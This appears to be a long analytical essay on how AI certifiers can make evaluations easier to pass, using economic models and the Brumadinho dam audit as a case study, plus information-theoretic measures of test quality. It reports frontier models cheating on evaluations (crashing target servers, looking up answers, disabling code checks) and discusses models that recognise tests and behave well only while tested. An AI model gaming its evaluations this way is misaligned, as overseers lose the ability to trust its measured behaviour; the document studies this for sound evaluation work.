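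A certifier can do the same with a choice of tests. Let *q* be the share of submitted systems that are flawed, and suppose that buyers will accept certified systems as long as no more than a share *t* of them are flawed. A certifier that wants as many passes as possible, and can design any test it likes, will pass every sound system. It will also pass flawed systems at the highest rate the buyers will stand:

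$$f=\frac{t}{1-t}\times\frac{1-q}{q}$$

With 30 percent of systems flawed, a perfect test would pass 70 percent. The formula gives these results instead:

| Largest flawed share that buyers accept (*t*) | Flawed systems that pass (*f*) | All systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 74% |
| 10% | 26% | 78% |
| 20% | 58% | 88% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% |

Demanding buyers get a fairly informative test, while buyers who would have taken the average system anyway get one that every system passes. In every row, the certifier makes the test as easy to pass as it can while keeping buyers just willing to buy. The certificate therefore leaves buyers hardly better off than no certificate would, and the gain goes to the clients and the certifier.

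A certifier with only the two tests in the earlier example could reach the same limit by mixing them. If buyers accept at most 20 percent flawed systems among those certified, the easy test alone isn't credible, because 28 percent of the systems that pass it are flawed. But if the certifier gave the easy test to a random 44 percent of its clients and the hard test to the rest, about 20 percent of its certified systems would be flawed. This works only if both groups receive the same seal and buyers can't tell them apart.

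Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the audience knows how the test was designed, which is the part of their model that fits AI certification least well. A buyer who sees only a seal can't punish a certifier for using a weaker test than the buyer would accept. Wary buyers would assume the test was weak and ignore the seal, even when the certifier had used the hard test. But trusting buyers would believe the seal, so a certifier may be able to go well past the limits in the table while still reporting its results truthfully.

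Models of certification as a business reach a similar conclusion. Chopra's *Employer Competition and Certification* studies a single certifier that sells tests to job applicants who know something about their own ability, as developers know something about their own systems. It builds on a 1999 model by Alessandro Lizzeri in which employers would hire the average applicant even without a certificate. There, the certifier sells an uninformative test to everyone and keeps all the gain. In Chopra's model, employers won't hire anyone without a certificate, so the tests must be somewhat informative. The certifier still makes them less informative than they could be by letting weak applicants pass alongside strong ones.

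Chopra also shows that buyers can lower their standards. When the certifier steers applicants toward the less selective of two employers, the more selective one loses applicants and so has a reason to lower its requirements. The limit *t* in the table could drift upward in the same way if AI buyers compete for a small number of certified products. So far this is only a theoretical possibility.

### Evaluators with aims of their own

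Research on gaming usually studies the people who take a test. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) considers how the test's designer may game it too. In its model, society wants to identify the subjects with some property but has to rely on an evaluator to check them. Society and the evaluator may each want a different set of subjects to pass, and the test may pass a third set. The paper defines a good evaluation as one that passes a subject exactly when doing so serves society.

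In the model, nobody involved in the two-test example would object to the easy test. Out of every 100 clients, 27 have a flawed system that passes it. Those clients are pleased, the certifier gains future business, and the people harmed by the false passes have no part in the transactions.

Grade inflation is the closest parallel that Laufer and colleagues discuss. They cite a study of 200 American colleges in which A grades rose from 15 percent of all letter grades in 1960 to 43 percent in 2009. Students want high grades, instructors who give them get better evaluations from students, and colleges want successful graduates and grateful donors. If only one college grades more strictly, it puts its students at a disadvantage, much as a certifier may lose clients if it makes its tests harder and its competitors don't. Grade inflation is worse at private colleges, even after accounting for selectivity.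 This fits the idea that institutions please the people who pay them, though other differences between private and public colleges could explain it.

The model classifies cases but does not predict how often evaluators will skew a test. It does help show what limits them. The hosts of the Tokyo Olympics paid for a springy running track because they wanted world records. They could have made it springier, but World Athletics, the sport's governing body, restricts track materials. An evaluator without such an outside limit can keep adjusting the test until it gets the result it wants.

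### The Brumadinho dam

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding back waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho. It killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, the German testing group, had declared the dam stable. The dam's owner, the mining company Vale, had hired the subsidiary. According to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026), Vale had to file such a declaration twice a year and would have had to stop operating the dam without one.

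*Relatório de Análise de Acidente de Trabalho* (2019), by the state's labour inspectorate, the Superintendência Regional do Trabalho em Minas Gerais, is the most detailed official account used here. It concentrates on the dam's factor of safety, the strength available to hold the dam up divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. Brazil's technical standard required at least 1.5 under ordinary conditions, and the dam met it. The standard set no minimum for a second calculation, which covered liquefaction, when a trigger makes waterlogged waste suddenly lose its strength and flow like a liquid. For that calculation, Vale and its consultants used a method by the American researcher Scott Olson, under which 1.3 was adequate and anything below 1.1 meant the dam would be unstable if something triggered liquefaction.

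In 2016 the consultancy Geoconsultoria calculated a factor of 1.3, rounded to one decimal place. The inspectorate found that Geoconsultoria had reached this figure by including laboratory tests and one type of field test that gave unusually high strengths. Olson's method relies on two other types of field test, which gave lower strengths. A second consultancy, Tractebel, reused Geoconsultoria's strength figure in September 2017 and March 2018 and also got 1.3.

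A third consultancy, Potamos, advised against this in a technical note of January 2018, explaining why the high results were unreliable and recommending only the two types of field test. In a separate study of the dam's risks, Potamos and TÜV SÜD's subsidiary had calculated a liquefaction factor of 1.06 by December 2017, which they raised to 1.09 in May 2018 after small changes to the soil data. They estimated that the dam would certainly fail if some event reduced the waste to its residual strength. They put the chance of such an event at 1 in 100,000, but wrote that they could not assess it accurately. The inspectors thought factors this low called for emergency measures.

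TÜV SÜD's subsidiary then carried out the audit behind the September 2018 declaration. It used the two recommended types of test, which the inspectors call prudent, and calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for the weakest of three cross-sections, too low to pass by Olson's method. The subsidiary argued that Brazil's standard set no minimum for liquefaction and that a trigger was unlikely, so any factor above 1 was enough. It added a small margin for calculation errors, citing a scientific article, and set the minimum at 1.05.

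The inspectorate points out that the article compares calculation methods and does not discuss acceptable minimums. An expert panel convened by Vale had set the minimum at 1.3 in December 2017, and TÜV SÜD had itself used 1.3 at other Vale dams. The inspectors conclude that the dam's declarations were possible only because consultants had counted or ignored parameters as it suited them.

The consultants therefore reached a pass in two ways. The earlier ones chose which measurements to count, much as an AI certifier might choose which tests to run. TÜV SÜD's subsidiary made a more informative measurement but lowered the pass mark to below the result. *English-Language Summary of the Last Safety Audit of the Failed Dam* (Emerman, 2019) notes that the audit disclosed the safety factor of 1.09, along with clogged drains, unreliable water-pressure data and faults that Vale had left uncorrected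 since earlier audits. In Emerman's reading, TÜV SÜD claimed only to be certain that the factor was above 1, not that the dam met generally recognised safety guidelines. Emerman also argues that the small margin allowed only for errors of calculation, while the main risk was incomplete knowledge of the waste itself.

The evidence on why the dam passed is much weaker than the evidence on how. Tractebel's engineer told the inspectors that the company had asked for more time in 2018 because the 1.09 seemed low. According to the engineer, someone in Vale's engineering staff replied that Tractebel did not seem confident and that TÜV SÜD had more experience, and Vale took the September declaration away from Tractebel. If this account is true, Vale was certifier shopping, but it comes from one interested party. The inspectorate also found that TÜV SÜD was managing drilling work on the same dam,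 so it was selling Vale other services. In an October 2018 email, a TÜV SÜD engineer called Vale "our biggest and best client". The email shows how much the business mattered, but it was about drilling delays and came after the declaration.

Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais go further and allege that the subsidiary issued a false report. According to Último Segundo's account of their case, emails from May 2018 suggest that the subsidiary's staff and a German manager knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* reports that the plaintiffs suing TÜV SÜD allege it certified the dam for fear of losing Vale as a client. Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite internal documents in which employees warned that the company could lose contracts if it refused. WirtschaftsWoche's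 reporters saw emails and messages seized by investigators. Their article, *Staudamm-Bruch in Brasilien*, concluded more cautiously that hopes of new business may have conflicted with the auditors' independence.

TÜV SÜD denies any legal responsibility. In a statement printed by Estado de Minas, it said that the declarations complied with the law and technical standards, that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued them, and that an official inspection in November 2018 had found no safety problems. It added that qualified engineers in Brazil had prepared the declarations without the German parent company's involvement. It also maintains that nobody has conclusively shown that its certification caused the collapse.

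One of TÜV SÜD's lawyers suggested in court in 2021 that blasting had probably caused the collapse, Der Spiegel's *Dammbruch in Brasilien* reported, but the evidence is against this. Seismologists at the University of São Paulo had told the inspectorate in 2019 that the first blast they detected near the mine that day came about six minutes after the collapse. A research institute in Barcelona, working for Brazilian prosecutors, also ruled out blasting in a study completed shortly after the hearing. According to WirtschaftsWoche, the institute identified the trigger as drilling supervised by TÜV SÜD's subsidiary. Whatever the trigger was, the argument for a minimum safety factor of 1.3 is that a dam should be able to survive one.

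No court has yet decided whether TÜV SÜD is liable. In Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors, along with two municipalities, are suing for more than 600 million euros under Brazilian law. The court began hearing testimony from engineers on December 2, 2026, and expects to rule in 2027. On the first day, a Brazilian engineer testified to having had no technical discussions with the German colleague whose role the court is examining, according to Antenne Bayern's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*.

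Munich prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into TÜV SÜD's role in the Brumadinho dam collapse in 2019 and have not brought charges. They expect to finish by early 2027, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*, and any charges may come too late for a trial before the legal deadline.

In Brazil, 15 people face homicide charges, 11 of them former Vale staff and four from TÜV SÜD. The hearings that will decide whether they face a jury are due to end in May 2027 (O Povo, *Brumadinho*, 2026). In June, Costa (*Brumadinho*, 2026) reported that one of Brazil's highest courts was considering requests that could void the criminal case.

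The Munich court also plans to ask a professor of geotechnics whether a factor of 1.09 was high enough, according to the Folhapress story *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). The professor's answer could show that the pass mark was too low, but evidence on whether the engineers lowered it to keep Vale's business will have to come from their messages and testimony.

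## Where an AI evaluation can be made easier

The engineers who declared the Brumadinho dam stable could reach a pass by choosing which measurements to count or where to set the pass mark. An AI certifier has at least nine choices of this kind, from what it counts as the system to how it words the certificate. Each includes an option that makes a pass more likely, usually with an honest reason for taking it. Researchers and public institutes have measured how far several of these choices can move a result, but their measurements don't show that any certifier has made a choice to please a client.

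### The two directions of a pass

A system passes a reliability test by doing its task correctly, as when a chatbot gives customers the right answers or a medical device spots a tumour. In a test for a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, the certifier tries to get the model to show the capability and clears the model if it doesn't. Tests for misbehavior work the same way, so a chatbot passes a test for leaking customer data if nobody manages to make it leak any.

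A more capable model can get a worse safety result. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2 but may count as less safe because it could help someone design a weapon.

Limiting a model's computing power during testing can help a client in one test and hurt it in another. Suppose that a model solves 35 of 100 tasks with little computing power and 47 with more. If the tasks measure reliability and the model must solve at least 40, the client passes only with the larger allowance. If they measure hacking skill and the model must solve fewer than 40, the client passes only with the smaller one. A certifier can therefore clear a dangerous model by testing it badly, and no one can tell from the result alone whether the certifier was lenient or clumsy.

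*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects errors that make agents' scores too high or too low. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Its score is too high if it looks up the answers or exploits a fault in the grading, and too low if its tools break, it runs out of time or the grader counts a refusal as an inability. Errors that raise scores make reliability tests easier to pass, and errors that lower them do the same for tests of dangerous capability.

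### The system, the risks and the access

A developer may sell the same model on its own, inside a chatbot with safety filters, and as part of other companies' products. The certifier has to decide which of these it is certifying. When AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested models' hacking skills this year, it wanted to know what the models could do, so it tested them without the developers' filters, which normally block dangerous requests. AISI pointed out that the public does not get the models in this form.

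A model is more likely to pass with its filters on. That is a fair test of the product as sold, but it shows little about what the model could do for someone who got past the filters. A certifier may also test a version that the developer replaces before the certificate appears, which is hard to avoid when testing takes weeks and updates are frequent. If a report gives only a product name, readers cannot tell which version the certifier tested, or with which filters.

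The certifier and the client agree which risks to examine, and a flaw outside that list cannot cause a fail. New York City's bias audits of hiring software, for instance, must cover sex and race but not age or disability. Some limit is necessary, and many risks are irrelevant to a given product. A broad label on a narrow set of tests is the warning sign in a report. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) and found that more than 95 percent of the questions in four of them mainly tested recall of facts. A model could earn a high "cybersecurity" score on one of these without being able to analyse an attack.

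Access limits what the certifier can find within that scope. Axios reported in July 2026, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that some outside testers of frontier models were getting days instead of weeks before a release. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap. Developers have reasons for such limits, including secrecy, scarce computing power and launch dates. But Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary, and he blamed this dependence for the short testing windows and limited access. This is one former insider's judgment, but it is about AI evaluators themselves, not an analogy with bonds or dams.

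Each of these limits favors the client in a test for dangerous capability. The report may mention them in a phrase such as "tested through the developer's interface over four days", or it may give no dates.

### The tests chosen

A certifier that wants an easy test for a leading model can choose from many. Axios reported that many frontier models were scoring highly on routine cybersecurity tests. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, said that if every model scores 95 percent, the developers may be training on the test.

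Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the top five models' scores with the expected measurement error and rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly saturated. Benchmarks with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, as did older ones, though the trend with age was modest. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

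A saturated benchmark can still be informative about some products. Even when all the leading models pass a test of factual accuracy, a badly built chatbot that runs on one of them may fail it. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation is good news when a test is valid and the models have mastered the task. Certifiers also have practical reasons to keep using old benchmarks, which are cheap and allow comparison with earlier systems. Replacements can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would require buying unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

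Some safety tests are easy for leading models because they mostly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 12 knowledge and reasoning benchmarks into one capability score for each model, then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Developers treated MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots satisfy their users, as a measure of alignment. Its rank correlation with the capability score was 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. That was higher than the average correlation among the capability benchmarks themselves, which was 0.68. The paper found high correlations for many safety benchmarks, though not all, and warned that developers could present a more capable model as a safer one.

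Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, returned to the question with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. BBQ is also often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model. The pattern has exceptions, such as tests of whether a model refuses harmless requests.

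A developer can raise its score on a bias test like BBQ by building a more capable model, without addressing bias. The most capable systems will therefore tend to pass whether or not they are biased. A certifier could choose BBQ for this reason, or because it is widely used.

A certifier's choice among well-regarded tests can also decide the verdict. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three benchmarks for agents. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It came second to last at resisting instructions planted by an attacker, and last at recognising harmless records of an agent's actions as harmless. Wang and colleagues stress that the benchmarks measure different things, so the different rankings don't make any of them invalid. But scores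 for well-known models are often public, so a certifier may know before it starts which benchmark its client will do well on.

Several well-known safety benchmarks also overlap. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three underlying factors explained 77 percent of the variation. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third benchmark all largely reflected how strictly a model refuses requests. A certifier could list them as three separate tests, although the second and third would add little to the first.

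Even thousands of tests can be useless if the system recognises them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant with a 50 percent chance of being misaligned. If misaligned, it would write insecure code in 1 percent of tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests as in use, 1,000 tests without insecure code reduce the chance that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. If it can recognise every test and behave well until testing ends, the chance remains 50 percent. Realistic tests reduce this risk, but they cost more to build than artificial ones.

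### Elicitation

A certifier testing for dangerous capabilities has to draw out what the model can do by giving it good instructions, suitable tools, enough computing power and repeated attempts. Evaluators call this elicitation. If they do it badly, the model appears less capable than it is.

The gap can be large. In the AISI-led study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models far larger token budgets than published evaluations usually allow. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

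| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

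The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The more worrying result for dangerous capabilities is that all ten models AISI tested on a set of 71 hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget did not reach the limit of their ability. Newer models generally achieved more with large budgets, so a test with a fixed small budget may miss more of what models can do as they advance.

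A small budget is sometimes enough. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget hardly improved one model's success on Cybench, another set of hacking tasks. But not every model levels off so early. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), most models stopped solving new Cybench tasks after about 50 uses of their tools, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving them after 800. The safest method is to keep raising the budget until the score levels off and then publish the whole curve, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. A single score at one budget doesn't show whether the model would have scored higher with a larger budget.

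Technical faults can have an even larger effect. Berriche and colleagues found that one benchmark, RedSage-Bench, cut off every answer at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 starts a new line while still reasoning, so the benchmark recorded blank answers. Fixing this, along with related settings, raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points. If this had been a reliability test, the client would have complained about the low score and somebody would have found the fault, but a client has no reason to complain about a low score on a test for dangerous capability.

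A certifier can make a reliability test easier by giving the system more computing power, better instructions and more attempts than any customer will. It then certifies a level of performance that the customer never gets.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records everything a model wrote and did during a test. Transcripts take a long time to read because one task can run to thousands of steps, and a certifier can report a complete set of scores without reading them.

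In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported that models had cheated successfully on several benchmarks in evaluations run by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. On one set of hacking tasks, models crashed the target server by overloading it instead of exploiting the vulnerability that the task was about. They did this in at least 4.8 percent of all runs on that benchmark. On other benchmarks, models found answers online or disabled the checks on their code, in at least 0.1 to 0.3 percent of runs. The automatic graders had counted all of these runs as successes, and CAISI discovered the cheating only when it later searched the transcripts.

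Those rates are low, but other evaluators have seen larger effects. NIST cites the testing company Scale AI, which found that models' performance fell by about 15 percent when it blocked their access to a website that hosts many benchmarks and their answers. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, all five models tested tried to break the rules of hacking exercises. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. AISI counted attempts, whereas CAISI counted successes. When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them could not replace reading the transcripts.

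Leaving transcripts unread also favors clients whose models cheat more often. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that cheating rates on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok.

A certifier should look for successes the system didn't earn when testing reliability, and for failures that don't reflect the model's real limits when testing for dangerous capabilities. Kirgis and colleagues list several causes of such failures, including missing tools, refusals and graders that reject correct answers. AISI once gave a model a hacking task that a configuration error had made impossible. Counting that run as a failure would have made the model look less capable than it was.

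A certifier could favor its client while appearing diligent. In a test for dangerous capability, it could check the model's successes for cheating and discard any that involved it, but never check the failures for broken tools. It would then truthfully report that staff had reviewed transcripts for cheating.

Even an impartial evaluator can find it hard to decide how to count cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, its usual rule, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. If a certificate required a time horizon below 24 hours, the model would pass under METR's usual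 rule and fail under either alternative. METR said it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

### Pass marks and second attempts

A certifier that sets the pass mark after seeing the result can always choose one that the system meets, as TÜV SÜD's subsidiary did for the dam at Brumadinho. In AI there is often no agreed pass mark, so an honest certifier may need to see some results before it can set a reasonable one. It can get those results by testing other systems before it tests the client's.

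Even a mark set in advance can be too easy if it uses the wrong measure. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied, shows a model records of an agent's actions and asks whether each is unsafe. Its main measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" would score

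$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.527}{1+0.527}=0.69$$

Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. With a pass mark of 0.65, a program that reads nothing would pass and all five models would fail. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, gives the same program 0.5, no better than guessing. F1 is a standard measure, so its use in a report wouldn't look odd, and to notice the problem a reader would need to know what score a system could get without any skill.

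If the system fails, the client will usually want to fix it and try again. Prompting such fixes is one purpose of certification, and a retest also gives sound systems that failed by bad luck another chance to pass. But retests help flawed systems more. In the earlier example of certifier shopping, trying a second certifier raised the share of flawed systems that pass from 15 percent to 28 percent. Retesting an unchanged system with the same certifier has the same effect if the two results are independent, but a smaller effect if the system fails for a stable reason.

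The closest measurements are of models revising their answers within one test, rather than companies revising products between tests. When McFadyen and colleagues counted the best of a model's repeated answers instead of its first, scores rose by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9 points if the model got no feedback and 25 if it was told after each try whether it was right. A certifier gives a client a similar advantage by revealing which questions the system failed and then asking the same ones again. Drawing new questions at random for the retest would remove much of that advantage.

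In a test for a dangerous capability, one clear success can be enough to show that the model has it. More attempts make a success more likely, which is bad for the client, so a lenient certifier would stop early.

### The wording of the certificate

The certifier can claim more in the certificate than the tests support, even if it did everything else well. AISI is more careful in describing its own results. It says that staff manually reviewed transcripts for all of its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated in those results without being caught. It also acknowledges that its methods may miss some cases.

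A certifier could write that a model "shows no dangerous cyber capability", or it could report the same result by saying that the model solved 3 of 40 hacking tasks with its filters on and a budget of two million tokens. The first version is easier for buyers to understand, but it presents a failure to find dangerous capability as evidence that the model has none. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing a safety score together with what it measures, how the evaluator calculated it and which models it covers. A seal on a website has no room for these details, so it has to point to a report that includes them.

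Most of these choices leave some trace, though often in working papers that only the certifier and the client hold.

| Step | Easy choice | Informative choice | Trace in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | Test only the filtered product, or a version about to be replaced | Test the version on sale, with and without its filters | Version number, settings and test dates |
| Risks in scope | Leave out the risks most likely to cause a fail | Start from how customers will use the product and explain each exclusion | Contract, and earlier drafts of the scope |
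| Access | Accept a few days on a capped connection | Ask for enough time, higher limits and the model's reasoning | Requests for access and the client's replies |
| Tests | Use saturated tests, or safety tests that track capability | Use tests that known flawed systems fail | Other systems' scores on the same tests |
| Elicitation | Reliability: give more help than customers will. Dangerous capability: use a small budget | Reliability: match real use. Dangerous capability: raise the budget until the score levels off | Instructions, tools, budgets and score at each budget |
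| Transcripts | Reliability: leave successes unread. Dangerous capability: leave failures unread | Read a sample of both | Saved transcripts, and notes of which ones staff read |
| Pass mark | Set it after seeing the result, or use a measure that needs no skill | Set it beforehand and compare it with a trivial strategy | Dated test plan and any later changes |
| Retesting | Repeat the same questions and report only the last attempt | Use new questions and report every attempt | Dates and results of all attempts |
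| Wording | Call the system "safe" | State the version, the risks tested and the limits of the tests | Differences between the certificate and the full report |

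## Measuring how much an evaluation could have revealed

Comparing whole evaluations requires a number for how much each one could have revealed about the system. Even a complete list of the easy choices in a certifier's working papers wouldn't show how much those choices mattered together. For example, two weeks of good red-teaming may make up for relying on a saturated benchmark. Medical researchers have worked on such numbers since the 1970s, because doctors also use imperfect and costly tests to find something hidden.

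### How many bits a test yields

Mutual information is the average amount by which a test result reduces uncertainty about a hidden state. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability *x*, the uncertainty is

$$H(x)=-x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

If 30 percent of systems have a certain flaw, the uncertainty about any one of them is *H*(0.3), or 0.88 bits. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, explains how to work out how much of a doctor's uncertainty a medical test removes, and the method carries over to AI. With *q*, *s* and *f* as before (the flawed share and the pass rates of sound and flawed systems), the overall pass rate is *P* = (1 − *q*)*s* + *qf*, and the mutual information between flaw and result is

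$$I=H(P)-(1-q)H(s)-qH(f)$$

For the easy and hard tests compared earlier, which cost 10 and 40, the formula gives these results:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates, sound and flawed | 99% and 90% | 95% and 30% |
| Mutual information | 0.03 bits | 0.34 bits |
| Information per 10 units spent | 0.03 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Information from a pass | 0.001 bits | 0.13 bits |
| Information from a fail | 0.81 bits | 0.97 bits |

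The hard test removes 38 percent of the uncertainty, and the easy test removes less than 4 percent. The hard test costs more, but it still yields nearly three times as much information per unit spent. A pass on the hard test gives a buyer who sees only certificates about a hundred times as much information as a pass on the easy one.

The formula requires estimates of *s* and *f*, which come from running the test on systems already known to be sound or flawed. Doctors call *s* the specificity of a test and 1 − *f* its sensitivity. The flawed share *q* is harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If only 2 percent of systems had the flaw, the same hard test would yield 0.04 bits instead of 0.34. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement* (Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti, 2022) describes a study of heart disease that avoided this problem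 by averaging over every possible prevalence. Publishing the result for several values of *q* would be simpler and would let readers choose the one they believe.

Mutual information is also hard to estimate when the result is a long transcript instead of a pass or a fail, especially if someone is trying to game the estimate. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) found that a measure based on total variation distance was more robust to such gaming. For a pass-or-fail test, the distance between the results of sound and flawed systems is *s* − *f*, which is 0.09 for the easy test and 0.65 for the hard one. This distance doesn't depend on *q*, but it is a cruder measure. A test that passes 99 percent of sound systems and 90 percent of flawed ones gets the same score as a test that passes 55 percent and 46 percent, although the first yields about six times as much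 information when 30 percent of systems are flawed.

### What the same budget could have bought

A certifier may learn little because it had little to spend. A measure of distortion should therefore compare the information the certifier obtained, *I*, with the most that anyone could have obtained on the same budget *B*:

$$\text{gap}=1-\frac{I}{I^{*}(B)}$$

The earlier certifier spent its budget of 40 on four easy tests instead of one hard one. If the four tests always give the same result, it learns 0.03 bits and the gap is 91 percent. If their results are independent, it learns 0.12 bits and the gap is 65 percent. The gap measures how far the testing fell short but doesn't show whether the certifier's incentives were the reason.

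The weak point is *I*\*(*B*), because nobody knows the best possible test. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) offer a way to approximate it. They trained small neural networks to do three auditing tasks, varying how much of the audited model each network could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. For each combination, they kept the best result from many attempts. Another method might do better with the same resources, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

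Their results also show why the budget should account for access. In one task, the network had to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. If it saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions, it did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. A certifier with the same access would have a gap of zero (strictly, zero divided by zero) because there was nothing to learn. That gap would not count against the certifier, and the fault would lie with whoever restricted the access. The total information is therefore worth reporting along with the gap, as is how much more the certifier could have learned with fuller access.

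Data and access to a model's internals can partly replace each other. In a second task, detecting lies by language models, 100 replies with access to one of the model's internal layers gave slightly better results than 3,000 replies without it. But more queries and larger networks helped more than internal access in estimating whether a model treats two groups differently.

*Designing Informative Actions* (2026) uses a related score to grade experiments planned by AI research agents. It divides an experiment's expected information by its cost and compares the result with that of the best affordable experiment. Experiments the agent can't afford score zero. This works for an agent that will run many experiments, but it would leave a loophole for a certifier on a fixed fee, who could run one very cheap test and get a perfect score while leaving most of the budget unused.

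Bits also don't measure harm. As Benish points out, learning whether a patient with even odds of survival has died carries as much information as learning how a coin landed. Suppose that 30 percent of chatbots are sometimes rude and 2 percent leak customer data. Even a perfect test for leaks yields only 0.14 bits, because the buyer was already fairly sure that the chatbot didn't leak. The imperfect hard test yields 0.34 bits when used to look for rudeness, so a certifier judged on bits alone would test for rudeness rather than leaks.

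The remedy is to weight the information about each flaw by the harm it does, and to compare the weighted totals. If a leak is 50 times as harmful as rudeness, the leak test scores 7.1 and the rudeness test 0.34. This brings the measure closer to its original purpose. According to Casagrande and colleagues, Good and Card set out to maximise the expected benefit of testing in the first paper to apply information theory to diagnosis, published in 1971, and suggested mutual information as a substitute because benefits are hard to estimate. With even a rough estimate *h* of the harm, it may be simpler to calculate the harm a test can be expected to catch, *hq*(1 − *f*).

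Someone other than the certifier and the client should set the weights before testing starts. Otherwise either of them could choose weights that make the tests already run look like the best available.

### Questions that separate strong systems from weak ones

Many AI evaluations consist of hundreds of questions, and it is possible to measure how informative each one is without labelling any system as sound or flawed. Item response theory, which the designers of school and university exams have used for decades, treats each test-taker as having an ability θ and each question as having a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The probability of a correct answer is

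$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A question with high discrimination is one that test-takers just above its difficulty usually get right and those just below it usually get wrong. How much an answer helps to pin down θ is called the question's Fisher information:

$$I(\theta)=a^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

A question gives the most information when its difficulty matches the test-taker's ability, so that the probability *p* of a correct answer is one half. The information shrinks towards zero for questions that the test-taker is almost sure to get right or wrong. Information from separate questions adds up if the answers are independent for a given ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

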